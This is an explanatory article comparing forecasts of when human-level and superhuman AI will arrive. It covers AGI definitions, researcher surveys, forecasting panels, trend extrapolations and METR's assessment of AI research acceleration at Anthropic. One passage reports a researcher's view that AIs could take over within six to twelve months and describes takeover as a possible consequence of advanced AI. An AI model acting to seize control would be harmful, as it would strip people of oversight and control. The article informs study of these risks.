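# When will human-level and then superhuman AI arrive? Five-to-seven-year, thirty-year and multi-century scenarios compared

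## What exactly is being forecast?

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI system that can do nearly all cognitive tasks about as well as people can. Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, is a system much better than the best humans at nearly all of those tasks. Researchers have been predicting human-level AI since at least the 1960s, with dates ranging from a few years to several centuries away. Some of the disagreement is about how AI progress works, and some arises because people compare dates for different events that they call by the same name.

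Takeoff is a period in which AI capability, and then technology in general, grows much faster than before because AI does the work of improving it. Any date for takeoff depends on how its start and end are defined. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, measure it from the full automation of coding to superintelligence. By that definition, takeoff can begin before human-level AI exists if systems become good at AI research while they are still poor at other things.

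### One word, several events

Mark Gubrud, who first used the term AGI in a 1997 article on military technology, meant systems usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine such definitions and replaces the single threshold with a series of levels. A "Competent" AGI reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while only a system that outperforms everyone counts as superintelligence.

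The word "skilled" matters a great deal here. The median adult cannot translate from Polish at all, so the meaningful comparison is with the median Polish translator. Other definitions make different comparisons. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) uses a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses one well-educated adult. METR's *AGI*, a short overview from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, requires expert-level work on the vast majority of non-physical jobs, including projects that last months. A forecaster could consistently expect AI to match the typical school-leaver years before it matches the expert.

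Definitions of superintelligence vary in the same way. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), requires much more than a system that beats the best individual. The system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem using 2010 technology, and do so perhaps ten times faster.

The forecast date also depends on whether the definition requires "most" tasks or "nearly all", because AI abilities develop unevenly. Hendrycks and colleagues split human cognition into ten equally weighted abilities and scored two OpenAI models on them. GPT-4, from 2023, got 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, got 57%, but GPT-5 scored zero on one of the ten, the storage of new long-term memories. An AI with such a gap could still meet a definition that requires most tasks, but one that requires nearly all of them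 won't be met until the slowest ability has developed.

Physical work may take AI the longest to master, which is one reason many definitions leave it out. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills and touch, and Morris and colleagues treat physical ability as helpful but not required for AGI. But the psychologist Gary Marcus once included cooking in an arbitrary kitchen among five tests for AGI. *Physical AI* (2026) treats "Physical AGI" as a separate goal, a system that acts effectively across tasks, surroundings and robot bodies, and learns new skills without a redesign for each job.

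A system can also meet any of these standards in a laboratory long before it changes much outside. Morris and colleagues would count it at that point, because their definition requires potential rather than deployment. Other definitions require real-world effects. METR's overview mentions thresholds of $100 billion in profits and 10% growth in world output, and the related term "transformative AI" refers to AI that brings change on the scale of the industrial revolution.

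The gap between the two dates depends on many practical matters. The 2023 essay *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab* lists ten, including cost, chip supply, reliability, robot bodies and willingness to adopt. By the figures of that time, the cost of running a given level of AI fell about tenfold every two years, so a system that started at $1,000 an hour would need six years to reach $1 an hour. Costs have since fallen faster. Genewein and colleagues use a conservative fourfold a year for computing costs, and they cite a measured fall in prices that averages thirteenfold a year on some benchmarks. The drop from $1,000 to $1 would take about five years at the first rate and a little under three at the second.

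Cheapness does not finish the job either. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, put the point to the interviewer Rob Wiblin in July 2026. A superintelligence fresh from a data centre might resemble a brilliant graduate, the best applicant for any entry-level post but without the experience that senior posts demand. Ord guessed that the gap would take between six months and 20 years to close, depending on the job. So one economist who asks when AI will be able to do accounts, and another who asks when it will have replaced most accountants, may agree about everything and still name years a decade or two apart. (The wording of survey questions moves researchers' answers too.)

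Under the loosest definitions, artificial general intelligence (AGI) has already arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, dates it to the arrival of large language models, the text-trained programs behind chatbots. He argues that generality is separate from level of intelligence, and that those models were already general. Joscha Bach, another researcher interviewed in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, objects that a truly intelligent system would not need the entire internet to learn. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. Neither gave a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

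Forecasting AGI seems useful despite the term's vagueness, at least while AGI is far off. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues for dropping AGI as a policy threshold and watching particular dangerous capabilities instead, because uneven progress leaves no clear point at which AGI has arrived. Ord is more tolerant of the vagueness and, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay from early 2026, compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers far below can sensibly plan for being inside it, but once the mist closes in they cannot name the minute they entered. This also explains why forecasters who expect AGI soon have moved to narrower milestones.

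The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses several milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as existing once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) exists once a company would prefer it to a team of the best human researchers working without AI. A top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A date quoted from the group means little unless the milestone is named, because the forecasts differ. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all thought that a SAR would probably arrive during 2027, but they gave TED-AI only a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

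Their forecast for the SAR also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. A forecaster who thinks a slowdown is likely would give a later date without that assumption. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord lists a related mistake among the common errors, which is forecasting what "could" happen instead of what "will". Some people also use "timelines" to mean the timing of something other than a capability. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six events that the word can refer to, including the first effects in the physical world and the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

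### Three ranges of dates

Forecasts of human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks, fall roughly into three ranges. In the near scenario, it arrives in five to seven years or sooner, which counting from December 2026 means by the end of 2033. In the thirty-year scenario, it arrives in two to four decades, between about 2046 and 2066. In the multi-century scenario, it takes more than a hundred years.

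The three scenarios rest on different arguments, so evidence against one does not necessarily weaken the others. People who expect the five-to-seven-year scenario mostly extrapolate measured trends, and many of them expect AI to speed up its own development. Those who expect thirty years tend to accept the trends but think that missing abilities or slow inputs will delay the final stage. Those who expect centuries argue that nobody yet knows the principles of general intelligence, so today's trends measure progress towards something else.

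Some serious forecasts fall in the gaps between the ranges. Ord's median is 2038 for AI that is capable of taking over the world and has at least doubled the pace of science. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work, at the early edge of the thirty-year range. Most careful forecasters put some probability on each range.

### What a median hides

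A median forecast is the date by which a forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. It is one point on a probability curve, which for AI usually rises quickly to a peak and then falls slowly over decades.

Ord's essay uses the example of Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who is usually placed in the short-timelines camp. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI at the level of top experts was 2028, but the forecast gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030. The middle 80% of the probability ran from 2027 to some time after 2050, leaving a one-in-five chance of a date outside that range. Summarizing this forecast as "four years" would report the median accurately but leave out how uncertain the forecast was.

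Confusion between a forecast's peak and its median has already misled readers. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and many readers took the year as a firm prediction. The writers later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Genewein and colleagues also point out that when growth is exponential or faster, small errors in the rate produce enormous errors in the outcome, and a median may then be of little use for decisions.

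### A worked example

The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from a survey. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the three scenarios a weight of one third. Suppose also that each scenario has a constant yearly chance of human-level AI arriving, with median arrival times of 6, 30 and 300 years. In a scenario with a median of m years, the chance that human-level AI has still not arrived halves every m years, so after t years it is 2^(−t/m). The forecaster's overall chance is the average of the three.

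| | Median 6 years | Median 30 years | Median 300 years | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival in the first year | 10.9% | 2.3% | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| No arrival after 7 years | 44.5% | 85.1% | 98.4% | 76.0% |
| No arrival after 10 years | 31.5% | 79.4% | 97.7% | 69.5% |
| No arrival after 28 years | 3.9% | 52.4% | 93.7% | 50.0% |

The combined median is therefore about 28 years, close to the thirty-year scenario, but there is also a 24% chance (100 − 76) of arrival within seven years. More than three quarters of that chance comes from the near scenario. Few people would ignore a 24% chance of something this large. The middle 80% of the forecast runs from about two and a half years to about 520 years.

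Other summaries of the same beliefs give different dates. The most likely year is the first, because the yearly chance can only fall as time passes without an arrival. The slow scenario raises the mean to about 162 years. Putting half the weight on the near scenario and a quarter on each of the others lowers the median to between 15 and 16 years, but raises the chance of arrival within seven years only to 32%.

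If ten years pass without human-level AI, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, multiplies each scenario's weight by the probability of that outcome under the scenario, then rescales the results to add up to one. The starting weights are equal and cancel out. The near scenario's new weight is 0.315 / (0.315 + 0.794 + 0.977), or about 15%. The thirty-year scenario rises to 38% and the multi-century one to 47%. The decade without human-level AI cuts the near scenario's weight roughly in half but doesn't come close to refuting it. The chance of arrival in the following seven years is still about 15%. The median, which is the number people usually quote, moves from 28 years ahead to about 61 years ahead, a much larger shift than the one in the underlying beliefs.

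The constant yearly chance is the weakest assumption here. It gives the near scenario a nearly one-in-three chance of a wait longer than ten years, so such a wait would not count heavily against it. Many people who hold that view in late 2026 are more confident of an early arrival. If the near scenario gave a 95% chance of arrival within ten years, its weight would fall to about 3% after ten years without arrival.

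## What dates do experts and forecasters give?

Most published medians for human-level AI fall between 2030 and about 2050. People who build or closely follow the most advanced systems tend to give the earlier dates. Broad samples of academic researchers give later ones, and in the largest survey the median was 2116 when the question was about occupations instead of tasks.

Opinions were even further apart at a 2018 conference on human-level AI in Prague, where several participants agreed to give a date on the spot. Pavel Kordik, a Czech computer scientist, said five years or later. Tomas Mikolov guessed 50 years, and Kenneth Stanley, then at Uber, gave a range of 20 to 2,000. Ben Goertzel, who ran the AI company SingularityNET, chose December 8, 2026, his 60th birthday. Some of these answers were jokes, according to the World Economic Forum's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI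 as smart as humans*. But the serious answers were hardly closer together. Goertzel expected human-level AI in under ten years, while Irakli Beridze, who headed a United Nations centre on AI and robotics, thought nobody could say with authority that it would happen at all.

### Surveys of researchers

Forecasts have long depended heavily on who is asked. In 2006, at a conference marking 50 years since the Dartmouth workshop that founded the field, 41% of the 123 people who voted said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Another 41% said it would take more than 50 years. Three years later, 21 people at a conference devoted to artificial general intelligence gave a median date of 2040 for a machine passing the Turing test, which requires it to convince judges that it is human.

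*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) includes both polls and reports a larger one from 2012–13. Müller and Bostrom wrote to about 550 people in four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association and the 100 most cited authors in the field. They asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning AI that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, and told respondents to assume no major disruption to science. The 170 people who replied gave median dates of 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. About one in six said the chance would never reach 90%. Müller and Bostrom excluded those answers, so the 2075 median is earlier than it would be with them included.

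Critics usually object to this poll's sample. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of the 170 respondents were leading AI researchers and that the AGI group was the most likely to reply. The AGI group did have a 65% response rate, against 10% for the Greek association, but this had a limited effect on the result. The AGI group's median was 2040, and the most cited authors' median was 2050.

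AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has since run much larger surveys of people who publish at the main AI conferences. The first, in 2016, drew 352 replies, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports its results. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the next two, which had 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. AI Impacts kept the term "high-level machine intelligence" but defined it much more strictly, requiring unaided machines to accomplish *every* task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2023 respondents gave this a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date had barely moved between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, and then came forward by 13 years in the year after ChatGPT appeared.

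Müller and Bostrom's 2040 and Grace and colleagues' 2047 rest on such different definitions that the later date does not show that researchers became more cautious. Even specialists confuse the two definitions because they share a name. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, mistakenly attaches the older, easier definition to the 2023 result.

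AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives some grounds for confidence that the people who answer such surveys resemble those who don't. The group wrote to about 20,000 authors, kept the invitation vague about the topic and paid people to take part, and 15% did. It then looked up demographic details for many who had not replied. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average, and they expect high-level machine intelligence sooner, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. A bigger weakness is that the 2023 answers are now more than three years old. AI Impacts ran a further survey in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon".

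Smaller surveys show that forecasts can depend strongly on which conference the respondents attend. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at two mainstream AI conferences and at the 2018 conference on human-level AI. Respondents at the human-level AI conference gave earlier dates and were more certain of them. Across all three, the median respondent expected that in 25 years AI would be able to automate 90% of the tasks people are paid to do, and that in 50 years it would be able to automate 99%.

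### All tasks or all occupations

AI Impacts asked about human-level performance in two ways and randomly assigned each respondent one version. Some gave dates for when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The others gave dates for "full automation of labor", when machines can carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The two medians were decades apart in each survey.

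| Year of survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

This makes little sense on its face. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, or one very complicated task, so machines that can do every task can do every job. The date for jobs should therefore be no later than the date for tasks.

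Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they list several possibilities. Only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Those asked about occupations may have been allowing for wars or bans, though these would have to last a very long time to explain the gap. A former AI Impacts employee, in the essay *High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, doubts that many respondents read the wording so closely. The phrase "automation of labor" may also suggest machines actually replacing workers, even though both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Or respondents may associate "task" with desk work and "occupation" with jobs like plumbing and nursing, in which case the gap would reflect an expectation that robots will take longer to master physical work.

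The questions asked just beforehand seem to best explain why the occupations group gave later dates. Respondents in that group first dated the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated and date that too. Many of the others had just dated items from a list of 39 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good high-school history essay, and respondents overall expected all but six of those to be feasible within ten years. Thinking about a very hard job would naturally lead people to give later dates than thinking about a simple task. The essay suggests checking whether people who happened to get harder example tasks also gave later dates for all tasks.

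A second wording effect runs through the same survey. Half the respondents named the year in which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance by certain fixed years. For the question about all tasks, the first method put the 50% point 17 years ahead and the second put it 34 years ahead. The two effects add up, as the unprocessed answers in Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, make clear. The median researcher asked for a year said that machines would have an even chance of doing every task in 20 years. The median researcher asked for a probability gave only a 10% chance that machines could do every occupation within 50 years. (The *average* answer for an even chance of full automation was 784,000 years, because a few people typed in enormous numbers, and so analysts rely on medians or on averages of probabilities.)

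Adamczewski combines the answers to the two questions and gets a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Combining them stops people from picking the answer they like, and Adamczewski found that the tasks figure gets far more publicity than the other. But if one group misunderstood its question, the average has no clear meaning. Both questions include physical work, so they set too high a bar for AI that can do nearly all *cognitive* tasks. The tasks date is probably the closer of the two for that kind of AI.

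Neither forecast deserves much weight. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in the same 2023 survey, the median chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033 was 5%, while the chance that it could do every task reached 25% in the early 2030s. These can't both be right, because an AI that could do every task could also do an AI researcher's job. Most researchers seem to have no settled view of when human-level AI will arrive and to form one when asked.

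Individual researchers also disagree more than any of the medians suggest. On the pooled question, a quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance of full automation by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. The first quarter includes the profession's sceptics, whose views a headline date of 2047 doesn't show.

### Panels and prediction platforms

AI researchers have no particular skill at forecasting. Forecasting groups try to make up for this by recruiting people with good track records on other questions or by pooling many guesses.

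In January 2023, Samotsvety (2023), a small team with an excellent forecasting record on geopolitics and technology, published its latest estimate of when AGI will arrive. To count as AGI, a machine had to pass as human in conversation with judges trying in good faith to unmask it, while competing against a person with top-5% general knowledge who can consult experts. On average, the team gave a 10% chance by 2026, 50% by 2041 and 90% by 2164. The eight participants' 50% dates ranged from 2034 to 2060, with a median of about 2038; two late answers raised the average. Two members gave no 90% date because they thought some other catastrophe might well come first, so the 2164 average leaves them out. Samotsvety also warns that its record comes mostly from questions settled within a year, and that members who find AI important may have been more likely to take part.

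Metaculus, a website that pools the forecasts of its users, has a much-quoted question on AGI with nearly 2,000 responses. A single system has to meet four conditions. It must hold up in a long conversation with judges who are trying to expose it, answer exam questions across many subjects, solve programming problems, and assemble a model car with a robot. In February 2026, 80,000 Hours reports, the users gave a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033. 80,000 Hours calls the definition both too strict and too loose. It's too strict because robotics lags behind the rest of AI, so a system could do most remote work and still fail over the model car. It's too loose because nothing in it requires long projects or original ideas. (80,000 Hours lists Samotsvety's forecast under the same definition, but Samotsvety's test has no robot in it.)

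The newest large panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which surveys the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, who answer alongside members of the public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records on geopolitical questions. In April and May 2026 the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. The organisers defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every primarily non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a median expert date of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065, and a superforecaster median of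 2047.

Those dates come with a condition that summaries tend to drop. The experts gave only an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 at all, and the dates apply *if* it does. Multiplying through gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median is somewhere in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because it combines medians from separate answers.)

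LEAP also defines the arrival of AGI unusually, as the point when more than half of the panel agrees that it exists. People disagree so much about the definition that a majority could take years to form. A similar question caused trouble in an earlier LEAP survey. Panelists predicted what share of the panel would one day describe progress as "rapid", and the report wrongly treated their answers as the probability of rapid progress, as *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* explains. For AGI, panelists do give a probability, but a majority would probably agree that AGI exists only some time after it has been built.

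LEAP's forecast for software tasks also suggests that its dates may be too late. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with 80% success. METR had already measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

The table lists the main forecasts. Adamczewski calculated the 80% dates for the 2023 survey using the survey's original method. The 80% date for occupations is an extrapolation far beyond anything the respondents considered.

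| Forecast | Made in | Event | Early date | 50% | Late date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | AI can do most professions as well as a typical human | 2022 (10%) | 2040 | 2075 (90%) |
| Samotsvety | January 2023 | AI passes a hard Turing test | 2026 (10%) | 2041 | 2164 (90%) |
| Grace and colleagues, tasks | October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2027 (10%) | 2047 | 2110 (80%) |
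| Grace and colleagues, occupations | October 2023 | Machines do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2037 (10%) | 2116 | 2843 (80%) |
| Metaculus, in 80,000 Hours | February 2026 | One system meets four conditions, including robotics | 2029 (25%) | 2033 | – |
| LEAP experts, in Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists, if this happens before 2100 | 2039 (25%) | 2050 | 2065 (75%) |

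### Named individuals in 2026

Individual forecasters change their minds faster than panels do, and in 2026 nearly all of them moved their dates earlier. During 2025, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch, several people had moved their dates later, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the forecaster Peter Wildeford. The Metaculus median also shifted later by about two years. Everyone in FutureSearch's comparison who revised a date between January and April 2026 made it earlier.

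Forecasts moved earlier again in November, after METR published its assessment of how fast research was accelerating inside Anthropic. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, now thinks that AIs could take over within six to twelve months, and wants a pause in development until safety catches up. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano set this out in three days of talks and an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, while the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also worries that some people are now overreacting, and thinks that much of the November shift came from people who should have changed their forecasts months earlier.

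These forecasts imply that systems at least as capable as people in the most important respects could exist within about two years, but none is strictly a date for human-level AI. A superhuman AI researcher might still be poor at law or medicine, and a takeover is a possible consequence of advanced AI that Christiano wants to prevent.

Employees of the leading companies have made similar statements without naming a year. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 of them wrote that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". John Schulman, who signed it, added that the companies are "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every metric of intelligence. Outside the industry, most of the 111 respondents in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About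 Artificial Intelligence* expect AGI-like systems within a few years.

### Who gives early dates, and why

In January 2025 the heads of the AI companies were giving dates two to five years away, earlier than any other group that 80,000 Hours reviewed. Self-interest is the obvious explanation, since a company that says it is about to build AGI can raise more money than one that says it might do so in 2050. People who doubt that AGI is near are also unlikely to found such a company. But these leaders see new systems months before anybody else does, and Todd (2026) judges in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that their recent predictions have been only slightly too optimistic.

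It has also become harder to explain these forecasts as a sales pitch. In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) raises the possibility that the motive was strategic, and a company near the front might profit from a slower race. But calling for a slowdown is an odd way to advertise a product, and a commercial motive does not easily explain why more than a thousand employees signed a public request for the tools to slow their own field.

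Academic researchers have less financial stake in an early date, but they have other incentives. Professors who wrongly predict AGI by 2028 will look gullible in two years, but they would never have to answer for predicting 2116. Talk of human-level AI was also faintly disreputable for decades. Müller and Bostrom avoided the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in their questionnaire partly because such terms put some respondents off. Most academics also work on one narrow kind of system and may rarely see the best models used to their full ability.

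Selection affects everyone else's forecasts too. People who volunteer for an AI forecasting survey usually think that AI matters. Respondents to the AI Futures Project's survey for 2025 gave a median date of 2030 for AI better than humans at every cognitive task, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. That is 17 years earlier than the researchers' date for all tasks, though the project's definition leaves out physical work. This kind of selection is hard to correct for because some people expect AGI soon as a result of working with AI every day, while others took up AI because they already expected AGI soon.

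Superforecasters are a useful check because they earned the title mostly on questions unrelated to AI. In 2022, before ChatGPT, a group of 33 gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by about 2048. The LEAP superforecasters of 2026 gave it roughly a 40% chance by 2047, after the same multiplication as for the experts. The two groups used different definitions, so the size of the change is uncertain. The LEAP superforecasters' dates are slightly earlier than those of the AI experts on the same panel, which would be surprising if early forecasts came mainly from enthusiasm for AI.

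## Why do some expect human-level AI within seven years?

The argument for an early date is that AI may soon automate AI research. AI systems are improving fast at writing code and running experiments, which make up much of the work of building better AI. If AI could do all of that work, companies could use it to develop whatever abilities were still missing, and human-level AI might follow within months or a few years. Most forecasters who reason this way therefore first try to estimate when AI research will be automated.

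These forecasters pick a measure of AI ability that has been rising steadily and decide what level would be enough to automate AI research. They extend the trend to that level, then choose a somewhat earlier date because they expect AI to speed up the work along the way. Choosing the level takes the most guesswork, because nobody has yet automated an AI company's research and seen what level is needed.

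Among these forecasters, five to seven years is now a cautious estimate. In *Import AI 455* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at over 60%. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt put the chance of full automation by the same date at a little under 30%, up from an earlier estimate of 15%. Greenblatt's estimate predates METR's November findings on Anthropic, which led several forecasters to expect automation in 2027.

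### From a trend to a date

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a given success rate. METR measured task length by timing experts on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model that succeeds half the time on tasks that take experts an hour has a 50% horizon of one hour. Its 80% horizon is shorter because the model must succeed more often.

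Horizons have grown exponentially, and the growth has become faster. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives a doubling time of about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By early 2026, METR's data implied a doubling roughly every four months.

An illustrative extrapolation might start from an 80% horizon of three hours in May 2026, close to the best that METR had measured by then. It might assume that AI can take over a company's programming once the horizon reaches one working year, or about 2,000 hours. That is a 667-fold increase, or about 9.4 doublings. At four months per doubling, the horizon would reach one working year after about 37.5 months, in the summer of 2029. The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds and doubling times.

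| 80% horizon required | Doublings | One every 4 months | One every 5.5 months | One every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 5.8 | April 2028 | January 2029 | October 2029 |
| One working year | 9.4 | July 2029 | September 2030 | November 2031 |
| Three working years | 11.0 | January 2030 | May 2031 | October 2032 |
| A hundred working years | 16.0 | September 2031 | September 2033 | September 2035 |

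The bottom threshold is 1,200 times the top one, but at the fastest rate this moves the date by less than three and a half years. Eleven of the twelve dates fall before the end of 2033. The extrapolation is therefore fairly forgiving about the threshold, so long as the trend continues and some finite threshold exists. (The dates are for automated programming. Human-level AI would come later.)

In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project shortened the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and cut the required horizon from three years to one, partly because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. Those changes move the date in the table from May 2031 to July 2029. Kokotajlo's own median for full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. His dates are earlier than the table's partly because the project's model allows the trend to speed up.

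Even a modest speed-up makes a large difference. Suppose that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches a working year in about 25 months, in June 2028, and a hundred working years about eight months later. However many doublings there are, they take no more than 40 months in total, so the horizon would pass every threshold by September 2029. The choice of threshold therefore matters little to a forecaster who expects this kind of curve. Forecasters strongly disagree about how much the curve will bend (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026), so their dates differ vastly.

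Lifland and colleagues also doubt that any finite horizon corresponds to the automation of coding. Horizons depend heavily on the kind of task. Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026, AI would have a 50% horizon of years or even decades on programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Such a model would pass most of the thresholds in the table but might still be unable to run a research project.

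In August the project therefore added a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work. The method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that uplift minus one was doubling every five months, and that 20-fold uplift would amount to full automation. On these estimates, uplift minus one would grow from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts full automation in May 2028.

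Raising the threshold from 20 to 32 delays the date by less than four months. The starting value matters more. A METR study measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 would move the date to 2030. Anthropic's staff estimated an average uplift of 4 in April, which would move it to September 2027. The uplift method therefore depends less on an uncertain threshold, but its starting value is hard to measure because people are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

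### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until November 2026, outsiders could not easily tell whether AI was speeding up its own development, because companies use their best models internally before releasing them. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, at Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace.

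For eleven weeks between August and October, a small METR team took a closer look at Anthropic, examining internal data on computing power, staffing and test scores, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

The main published evidence is an internal Anthropic index that combines many test results into one score. The index used to rise by about 15 points a year and now rises by about 29, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though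 it would not be surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and it falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR suggests two possible reasons for the lower figure (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration is measurement error.

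Most of the tests also have answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three public measures but warned that they mostly cover programming and mathematics. Companies have concentrated on those fields, partly because automatic checking suits reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for correct results. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

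METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative in reaching these conclusions, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its broadest conclusions, and it says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Readers can check some of the reasoning about test scores but have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

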